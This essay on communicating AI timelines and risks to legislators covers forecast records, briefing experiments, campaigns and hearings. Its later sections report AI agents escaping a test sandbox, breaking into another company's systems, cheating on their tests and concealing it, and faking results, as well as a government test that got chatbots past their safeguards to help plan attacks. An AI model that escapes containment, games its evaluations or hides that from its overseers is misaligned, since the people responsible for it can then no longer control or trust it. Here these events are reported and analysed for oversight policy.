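| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
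| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd includes his own forecasting errors. Some of his forecasts were too slow, but his median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 looks too high. He attributes his early errors mostly to doubt that the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, so his forecasts were too slow when the new trend continued.

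These six mistakes are related, because someone who underestimates how fast models are improving will make the same error about mathematics, programming and time horizons. If progress slowed for a year, many of the same people would overestimate it at the same time. "Almost everyone" is also a little strong. Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median was close on most tests. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The clear miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

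For legislators, the most important exception is the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and they were right. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been correct, but asks where the growth and job losses are. A witness's good record of predicting AI capabilities is therefore some reason to trust their predictions about the next models, but much weaker evidence that they can predict unemployment.

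### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The title gave the group's single most likely year, which many readers took as its prediction, but the group's median dates were later. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 50% spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the total chance reaches 50%. A witness who names a year should say whether it is the most likely year or the median.

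In December 2025 the group moved its dates later. Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of "around 2030", while the group's new model put superintelligence in 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported this as a delay to a "doom timeline". In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead again shortened the forecasts slightly, with somewhat more confidence in them, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

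The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Only six weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had told the Senate that the odds were even by the end of 2028.

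METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They had not settled on an explanation for the error. Simple extrapolations that did not use the model mostly pointed to dates between late 2027 and mid-2028.

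A good forecaster should change a forecast when new evidence arrives, and revisions in both directions are more reassuring than a date that only gets later. But when an event happens that had almost no chance under a model three months earlier, that is also a reason to distrust the model's confidence. If Anthropic's true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's wide range, the group has moved its dates too far. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argued that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing happens in 2027.

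A senator who heard the testimony in September but never saw the November update is relying on an outdated forecast. Witnesses can prevent this by dating the forecast in their testimony and, when it changes, sending the committee the new forecast and the reason for the change.

### Missed dates and vague warnings

People can remember a missed date after forgetting the reasons for it, as happened with Hinton's radiology forecast. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that claims of imminent AGI also sped up the race that many of the people making them wanted to slow, by giving AI companies free publicity and persuading the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. It's hard to know how much the warnings contributed, since the companies were making similar claims themselves. Marcus also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says such forecasters have been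 wrong almost without exception. The results that Todd collected contradict this for forecasts of AI capability.

Vague warnings are less risky to give but less useful to legislators. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's AI chief, wrote that how humanity acts over the next year "will have great consequence" for the future. Nothing that happens by November 2027 could show this to be wrong, and it doesn't help an appropriations committee decide whether to fund a testing agency in 2027 or 2030. A sceptic's claim that AGI is "nowhere near" has the same problems, since it could mean five years or 50.

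A checkable statement needs an event that people can recognise, a date, a probability and someone to judge the result. "AI will replace AI researchers in 2027" has a date but claims certainty, and its event is hard to see from outside. A witness who thought it more likely than not could say (the percentages here and below are only examples):

> "As of today, I think there's about a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 at least one AI company could stop using human researchers without its research slowing down. There's a 40% chance that it takes longer, possibly much longer. The public won't be able to see whether it has happened, so I'd ask an independent evaluator with access to the companies to report to you in January 2028."

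"AI will transform the economy sooner than people think" has no date, number or test. Productivity offers one:

> "I think there's about a 25% chance that American productivity will grow by more than 3% a year, on average, from 2027 to 2029. It has grown by about 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the figure every quarter. If growth is still near 2% at the end of 2028, I'd lower my estimate of how fast AI is changing the economy."

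Productivity growth could pass 3% for reasons unrelated to AI, so a careful committee member would also ask whether the industries that use AI most were growing fastest. A sceptic can use the same wording with a probability of 5% instead of 25%, and the committee can compare the two forecasts after 2029.

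## Choosing facts, stories, demonstrations or private briefings

Once witnesses have settled on dates and odds, they can give measurements, tell a story about someone AI has already affected, demonstrate a model, or explain the argument in a private meeting. Political scientists have tested a few of these choices on sitting American state legislators by randomly varying the messages they sent to each office and comparing what the offices did next.

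### Stories and expert information

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) compared stories with expert information in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed about 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all in the country.

They wrote six emails in three pairs, all inviting the legislator to a webinar that December. In each pair, one email stressed economic and technological competition, and the other stressed ethics and social effects. The first pair told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition. The second pair gave expert information with a fact sheet. The third, for the control group, only described the think tank and linked to its website.

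An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked the link to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%, so stories did at least as well. Schiff and Schiff found that legislators in both parties were as interested in competition as in ethics.

These are relative increases. If 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, about 128 would have done so after receiving expert information and 134 after receiving a story. A click takes a second and may come from an aide looking for something to show the member, so it doesn't mean that anyone believed the email or changed a vote. The emails were about AI policy in general, so the experiment can't show which format best explains how fast AI might change society. But it suggests that an expert who opens with a story won't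 lose the attention of offices that wanted facts.

Legislators in well-staffed legislatures engaged much more than others, as did those in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. An email campaign will therefore tend to miss part-time legislators with few staff, who probably need the information most. Few legislators heard much about AI in 2021, and an aide who now gets several emails a day about it may ignore both stories and fact sheets.

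### Experiments on bills and public statements

Other experiments measured things that cost a legislator more than a click. None of them was about AI.

| Experiment | What legislators received | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer, 2015 | Briefings from a legislative staffer on veterans' bills | Cosponsorship | Up about 5 percentage points |
| Camp and colleagues, 2016 | The same kind of briefing, from a staffer | Cosponsorship | Up about 4 percentage points |
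| Camp and colleagues, 2016 | The same briefing, from a citizen advocate | Cosponsorship | No detectable effect |
| Camp and colleagues, 2016–18 (three experiments) | Information from lobbyists for colleges | Supportive tweets | No detectable effect |
| Scott and colleagues, 2020–21 | Up to 75 emails from researchers | Research language in Covid posts | Up 24% |

Legislators cosponsor a bill to show publicly that they support it. In the 2015 experiment, fewer than one in ten legislators cosponsored the average veterans' bill, so the increase of 5 percentage points made a briefed legislator about 60% more likely to cosponsor. That is a large effect for something as simple as a briefing. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) concludes from this and two related experiments that information works mostly by making legislators less uncertain, and that it works best on bills they are already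 inclined to support. Signals from close colleagues also mattered more than earlier research had suggested, and they made briefings more effective.

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) then asked whether it mattered who gave the briefing. In 2016 they worked with 81 of the 99 members of a state's lower house, which was considering 16 bills to help veterans. All the bills had costs, and business groups opposed one that encouraged paid leave on Veterans Day. A staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus explained four of the bills to some members in person, while a disabled veteran who knew many of the members gave others the same information.

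The advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list, but they were no more likely to support the bills he had explained. The staffer's briefings raised support by an estimated 4 points, after correcting for the unusual mix of bills the staffer had received by chance. Without that correction, the estimate was more than 10 points.

Camp and colleagues think legislators trusted the staffer more because the staffer was nonpartisan. This is plausible, but the experiment had only one advocate and one staffer, so the difference could also have come from how well each explained a bill. The advocate's list had 24 legislators, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

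The other three experiments took place in a northeastern state with a full-time legislature. In two of them, a private college's lobbyist asked about 200 legislators to tweet their support for two budget items, and also sent some of them a one-page research summary. The summary made no detectable difference. In the third, the president of a trade association emailed economic forecasts to some legislators and nothing to the rest, and nobody in either group tweeted. Some legislators may never have seen the emails, although replies show that others did.

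Researchers elsewhere have had more success, though facts alone don't seem to explain it. Camp and colleagues cite a study in which lobbying an aide made the legislator 12 points more likely to publicly support a budget item, but only if the lobbyist took the aide to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol. In another study, phone calls from constituents may have had an effect, but calls from an interest group's staff did not.

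The most encouraging result for scientists comes from a trial of a programme called SCOPE. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, assigned 3,034 state legislators who sat on health committees to the programme and left out another 1,016. For about a year, legislators in the programme and their staff got an email from a named researcher once or twice a week. Each email linked to a one- or two-page summary of research on a subject legislative staff had been asking about, and the researcher offered to answer questions.

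Scott and colleagues searched the legislators' posts about Covid for phrases such as "data shows". Legislators who received the emails wrote 24% more posts with research language. They used technical terms, such as the names of statistical methods, in 67% more posts, but wrote 31% fewer posts about producing or sharing new knowledge. These counts measure legislators' language, not their accuracy, since a post can cite data and misread it.

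The results of the trial and the lobbying experiments seem to conflict on whether emailed research affects what legislators say in public. One possible reason is that legislators trust researchers more than lobbyists. Surveys that Scott and colleagues cite found that legislators consider university research more trustworthy than research from advocacy groups and think tanks. But the trial also sent up to 75 emails instead of one or two, at a time when every health committee needed the information, and without requesting endorsements. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

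Many people who testify about the pace of AI are employed by AI companies, campaigns or think tanks, so this research gives them a reason to send their evidence to committee staff or the Congressional Research Service as well as to members. Experts who do this lose some control over the message, because nonpartisan staff may add the case for slow change or leave out an expert's favourite argument, but the legislator gets a more balanced account.

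### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The largest body of practical experience comes from ControlAI's meetings with British parliamentarians. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians came in person to 126 of them. About 42% of the meetings were with members of the House of Commons or their staff, 35% with the House of Lords, and most of the rest with the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

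ControlAI asked the people it briefed to support a short public statement. It begins by saying that Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then says that specialised AI brings benefits, that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. The first several staffers and members to see the statement all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

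They were wrong. Early in the campaign, about a third of the parliamentarians ControlAI contacted signed its statement, and more than 100 had signed by February 2026. This is good evidence that the word doesn't put off every politician, though a milder statement might have attracted more of them.

It is much weaker evidence that the briefings changed anyone's mind. People who agree to meet a campaign group about AI are probably more worried about it than those who ignore the invitation. Some legislators signed by email without a briefing, and others signed in person before their meeting started. García Martínez also gives sexualised deepfakes, the visible pace of AI development and a growing number of emails from constituents as reasons for the interest.

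A signature also reveals little about when a member expects AI to change society, because the statement contains no date. A member could sign it whether they expect superintelligence in 2028 or 50 years from now.

The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, and the next 30 or 40 came at a steady rate as ControlAI held more meetings. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and the campaign grew faster. This fits Zelizer's finding about signals from close colleagues, although worrying news about AI could have produced a similar acceleration.

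On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Their assessment is not independent, because both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The two writers disclose all of this and invite criticism.

By its own count, ControlAI had 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, after 16 months and more than 160 meetings, with about three staff working on the British parliament. Among politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, 48.5% went on to sign, up from about one in three earlier. ControlAI may have got better at explaining the problem, later members may have felt safer signing after their colleagues had, or the two figures may cover different groups of people.

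According to the paper, ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate of any campaign compared, but this depends on whether members of the Lords are counted. ControlAI had 93 supporters across the two houses, or about 70 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, recruited 192 members of the Commons and 54 of the Lords in five and a half years, or about 45 a year. In the Commons alone, ControlAI gained only about half its supporters, or roughly 35 a year, while the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 members in about 12 months. The People's Pledge had favourable polls and well-known politicians behind it, so ControlAI's result is still impressive for an unfamiliar subject.

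None of these comparisons shows what would have happened without the briefings, which is what an expert deciding whether to spend a year on private meetings needs to know. ControlAI could find out by copying Zelizer's method. Suppose it listed 200 parliamentarians willing to meet, briefed 100 of them, chosen at random, in the spring, and briefed the rest in the autumn. If 48 of the first group and 15 of the second had signed by the summer, the briefings would explain about 33 of the 48 signatures. ControlAI could also ask both groups when they expect AI to outperform experts at most work, to test whether a briefing changes beliefs about how fast AI will advance.

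### Demonstrations

Several groups show legislators what AI can do instead of describing it. CivAI, a nonprofit, does this for state lawmakers. None of the experiments above included a demonstration, so the case for demonstrations relies on common sense. A legislator who watches a model do something doesn't have to trust an expert's description or understand a chart.

A demonstration can mislead because the presenter usually chooses the example and knows that it works. A model fails about half the time on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, but the presenter could show only a success. A failure can also mislead, since a member who sees a chatbot get an easy question wrong may decide that AI is all hype. Commonplace's *Measuring Machine Intelligence with Chris Painter*, the notes to a podcast with METR's president, describes viral demonstrations as snapshots that reveal little about how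 AI behaves in complex real-world settings.

Presenters can avoid much of this by letting members choose the task and telling them how many attempts failed in rehearsal. They can also run the same task on a model from a year earlier. The comparison gives members some sense of how quickly AI is improving, which a single demonstration can't, although two results aren't much of a trend.

In the spring of 2026, the GAO covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to investigate how people could misuse commercial AI. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario with mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid. At first, all four refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable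 information from each platform in less than 12 hours. The GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable" and withheld its methods when it published the report on 18 November.

Kevin Walsh of the GAO said the results showed that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The tests support that statement well, because investigators only had to get past a safeguard once to show it was possible, and they did so on every platform they tried. The source also makes the finding more credible to legislators, because the GAO works for Congress and sells no AI.

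Hassan went further and said that a terrorist could log on and leave within 12 hours with a "concrete playbook". But the investigators had used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and a less skilled person might have got less from the same answers. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that some responses contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. Anthropic asked whether AI had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its investigation's scope.

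The GAO tested each platform at one point in time, so its results don't show whether the danger is growing. OpenAI later took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and gave them to a newer model, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. This suggests that OpenAI's safeguards improved against those requests, but the company ran the check itself, and a determined investigator would have changed the requests. A yearly test by the GAO would be more informative, especially if it compared people who had both AI and the internet with people who had only the internet.

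Hassan also said that without action by Congress, a major AI-assisted attack was a question of "when — not if". The tests can't establish this, because an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, whether they can get what they need and whether the police stop them. But a committee can decide that the tests justify a law to improve safeguards without being certain that an attack will happen.

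### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Real incidents have an advantage over demonstrations because nobody staged them to persuade a legislator. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents when some of them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two months later, the incident was the main example at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents.

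One of the witnesses, METR's president Chris Painter, told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). He could offer some because two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did (MeriTalk, *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*).

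Painter began with numbers. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents, or 7% of the 10,000, took part in the attack. Painter also told senators that agents do so much work so quickly that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI to monitor AI. A person reading one message or file a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 146 working days to read all 70,000.

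Painter then said that the break-in, which news reports had concentrated on, was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The agents had been working out how to cheat on their tests, and they spent days trying to hide it. This matters for policy because agents that cheat and conceal it are a problem for the company that trains them, whereas better security at companies like Hugging Face might be enough if the break-in were the whole problem.

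His written testimony also related the incident to others across the industry. In May, two months before the break-in, METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or faking results. These earlier cases made it harder for a senator to dismiss the break-in as a freak accident at one company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies track such incidents and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

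Finally, Painter's request followed directly from the evidence. He wanted companies and the government to publish more about what AI can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. A legislator could support this without accepting any forecast about superintelligence. Several senators supported more public reporting of incidents, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

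A careful witness should mention the limits of METR's investigation. It mainly covered one week in July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and it did not establish when OpenAI found out. The investigators also could not question the internal model behind most of the attack, according to a letter from Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman.

People also disagree about how far the incident applies to AI in ordinary use. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* quotes the security researcher Dan Guido, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, agrees that OpenAI's choices caused the incident but argues it showed that AI agents able to break into other companies' systems, which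 policymakers had treated as a future concern, now exist.

Both are right, because the incident shows what agents could do in July 2026 with some safeguards missing, but not how often a customer's agent would do the same with the safeguards on. Companies still have to run tests like this one to learn what their newest models can do, so the conditions that led to the break-in will come up again.

One incident also cannot show that the danger is growing. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* notes that Anthropic and Meta had also reported breaches by their agents by September, but companies may have been looking harder after July. Incidents can also rise because more agents are in use. If incidents doubled in a year while companies ran ten times as many agents, each agent would be 80% less likely to cause one. To tell whether a rise came from riskier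 agents, more agents or closer scrutiny, Congress would need full reports of incidents and of how many agents each company runs. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried at the hearing that many incidents may never become public.

Other witnesses used the same incident to support larger claims. Marius Hobbhahn called the recent cases "warning shots" and said people might be less lucky next time. Kokotajlo used the number of agents in the attack to describe the far larger groups that might one day do AI research. A senator who finds Painter's account convincing still needs separate reasons to believe Kokotajlo's, because the events of July don't show when companies will automate their research.

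Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told the subcommittee about an attack that failed. An AI system had directed an attacker towards the industrial network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and had quickly tried thousands of passwords, but the utility had replaced its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" and not necessarily inventing new kinds of attack. Stories like this are useful to legislators because they show what worked as well as what went wrong, but they are easy to leave out because a failed attack is less alarming.

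A witness who wants to use the July incident without overstating it could say:

> "In July, about 700 AI agents broke into another company's computers during a test, and nobody had told them to. The developer had left some safeguards off, so I can't tell you how likely this is in everyday use. I also can't tell you whether it's getting more common, because companies don't have to report every case. I'm asking you to require them to."

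### Which format suits which claim

A committee may want to know what AI can do now, whether it is improving, or how it will affect society. An expert who has time for only one kind of evidence should choose the kind that best answers the committee's question.

| Format | Capability now | Trend | Future effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements repeated over time | Good, for the tasks tested | The best evidence available | Only as one input to a forecast |
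| Story about one person or event | Shows that something has happened once | None | Helps members imagine an effect, but isn't evidence for it |
| Live demonstration | Good, if members know how often it fails | Weak, even with an older model for comparison | None |
| Covert test by an official body | Good, for the versions tested | Only if the body repeats the test in the same way | None without evidence about who would misuse AI |
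| Incident with an outside investigation | Good, under the conditions of the incident | Only with full reporting and the number of agents in use | Shows what to prepare for, but not how likely it is |
| Private briefing | As good as the evidence the expert brings | As good as the evidence the expert brings | Useful for explaining a forecast, if members also hear from someone who disagrees |

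## Objections and responses in legislatures since 2023

In December 2023 the US Senate held a forum with "Doomsday Scenarios" in its title. In May 2025 a Senate committee called its hearing "Winning the AI Race". By September 2026 a House Republican wanted a special session of Congress on AI, and a senator was asking whether to make recursive self-improvement illegal. Throughout this period, experts made much the same argument about the speed of AI, though with more evidence each year, so the argument alone doesn't explain why legislators' reactions changed so much.

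### Curiosity, competition and alarm

The 2023 forum on doomsday was part of a series that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised to teach senators about AI. One speaker, Omaar (2023), a policy analyst at the think tank ITIF, considered much of the doomsday talk misleading. Inviting a sceptic suggests more curiosity than alarm. Still, Omaar told the senators that they could not know which experts were right and should study the risk.

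By early 2025 Schumer was warning that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind "everywhere", according to The New Republic's *AI Execs Are Demanding Government Support*. That February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, *How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026). At the May hearing, according to The New Republic, senators of both parties did not ask the executives what AGI was or why their products were essential to national security.

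The mood changed again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people or accounts viewed the post within days. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*).

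Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session, and Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed. President Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

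Later that month Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that included outside safety audits. Congress has passed no law on the most advanced models. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to set limits on AI, but legislators have not agreed on the main ideas for a bill.

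### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian legislators were discussing superintelligence before the break-in and Coxon's resignation. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first by thanking ControlAI for helping with his speech. He feared there might be only five years to act, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes the official record. Baroness Cass thought there might be less time.

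The second debate, on 29 January, was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt, the Labour peer who secured the debate, also thanked ControlAI. About half of the ten speakers besides the minister supported a moratorium or ban, while the others thought one unenforceable, politically impossible for now or wrong (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Members of the main parties were on both sides, and nearly all the speakers accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous. About two years earlier, a Lords committee had called fears for human existence exaggerated, though it had not ruled out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

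Peers often quoted experts loosely. Fairfax said that Amodei put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25%, but Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which includes outcomes other than extinction. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said many experts expected superintelligence within five to ten years. Five days later Lord Ranger, a Conservative, said most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Neither named a survey, and superintelligence is not quite the same thing as AGI.

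Ministers responded that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 20 years. They preferred to regulate most AI where people use it, through existing regulators, and pointed out that the government's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. Clement-Jones objected that regulators could not control the use of something more intelligent than themselves. He also complained that the government had promised binding rules in July 2024 but had neither produced a draft nor held a consultation.

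In Canada, the House of Commons ethics committee began its hearings on AI in late 2025. Luc Thériault, who had proposed the study, told the committee that the experts' 2023 statement on extinction "blew me away" (Canadian House of Commons, 2025). On 26 November, Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told the committee that continuing the race to superintelligence with today's methods would likely end in human extinction. The other witness, the privacy lawyer Antoine Guilmain, advised members to improve existing laws and take their time.

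Another member, Gabriel Hardy, recalled scientists who had supposedly said that travelling at 100 km/h in a car would kill people, and asked how AI was different. Bourgon conceded that many past warnings about technology had been wrong, though not the ones about nuclear weapons. He thought AI differed from earlier technologies because it might automate the work of automating things. This explains why change might be faster, but it doesn't establish when faster change would come.

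Most later hearings had a less even mix of witnesses. At one, according to openparliament.ca, the witnesses were the Privacy Commissioner and three people known for warning about AI: David Krueger, Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), says the group's work led to both the Lords debates and the Canadian hearings. The thanks from Fairfax and Hunt support his claim about Britain. The cause is less clear in Canada, because Thériault gave his own reason for proposing the study, although a campaigner may have shown him the statement. Neither country has passed a law on superintelligence as a result.

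### What moved legislators

Staff at AI companies had warned the public before Coxon did, but with much less effect on politicians. Lichtenberg compares several of these warnings:

| Warning | Reach | Recent incident | Public view of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million views | None like Hugging Face | Hardly an issue |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million views in 48 hours | None like Hugging Face | Turning against them |
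| Staff letter, July 2026 | More than 1,100 signatures | Hugging Face, the same month | Mostly opposed |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 100 million views | Hugging Face, two months earlier | Mostly opposed |

Coxon was less senior than Leike and his message was similar, so neither his rank nor a new argument can explain the difference. But his was the only one of the three resignations that followed a serious incident and came when most Americans already opposed new data centres. There are too few cases to work out how much each factor contributed.

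The order of events partly shows what prompted these responses. The government introduced a voluntary security review for new models in early August, after the break-in but before the resignation. Two House Democrats, Ted Lieu and Bill Foster, discussed a select committee on AI with their party's leader the week before Coxon resigned, according to the Hindustan Times. The incident had therefore already prompted some people to act. But Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about the July break-in only in the week of Coxon's post. The post may have renewed interest in the incident, or members may just have been preparing to return from their summer recess on 14 September.

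Arguments have persuaded at least a few legislators. Representative Greg Casar became worried after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, according to thezvi, a blogger who shares their concern. The Lords debates and Thériault's reaction also show that arguments can get attention without a recent disaster, at least when well-known scientists support them. But these legislators chose to speak on the subject, so their reactions are weak evidence of what would persuade their colleagues.

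Insiders seem to have made the argument more urgent. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, used to struggle to get meetings with members of Congress. After Coxon's resignation, about six members came to a meeting he had planned with one representative and asked questions such as "How much time do we have?" A communications adviser told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times, that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Few senators had heard Yoshua Bengio testify in 2023.

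Public opinion is the hardest influence to isolate. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The Democratic pollster David Shor found that the issue's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year, but it still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues. Members may have been responding to voters who were already angry about data centres and electricity bills. If so, a warning about superintelligence gave them another reason to criticise unpopular companies.

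A researcher could separate these causes by reading every member's newsletters and posts from June to October 2026 and noting when each member first mentioned losing control of AI. A jump in late July would suggest that the incident prompted them, and a jump in the second week of September would suggest that Coxon did. If members from districts with disputed data centres spoke up earlier than others, public opinion probably mattered too.

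Coxon's huge audience is not evidence that he was right. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so a legislator who became worried in September still has to look at the evidence about AI.

### Hype, rivals and the speaker's interest

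Critics who accuse AI companies of hype say that executives exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors and government support, and how dangerous it is in order to get rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, told the Lords in January that there was "a great deal of hype" around AGI.

There is good evidence that the companies' testimony has served their interests. At the May 2025 hearing, Altman predicted that AGI would be the most powerful tool ever created but admitted that the term was "weakly defined". The New Republic contrasts this vagueness with OpenAI's precise requests to the government, which included overriding state AI regulation, loosening copyright, giving AI developers government data and speeding up power projects. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

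This supports the first charge better than the second. In 2025 the companies mostly used AI's promise to ask for help and fewer rules. The charge about shutting out rivals fits 2023 better, when Altman proposed licences for powerful AI. A legislator can test that charge by asking whether a proposed rule would apply only to the few companies that train the most advanced models, because a rule that exempts small developers does little to protect large ones from their competition.

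Neither charge fits Coxon well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Cruz called the risk scary but shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said leaving was his own decision.

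Even if Coxon had no financial motive, his evidence is narrower than many readers assumed. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate, not fake. He could describe first-hand what his colleagues believed and how models behaved in tests, but his claim about the end of the decade was a forecast, and a committee should judge it as one.

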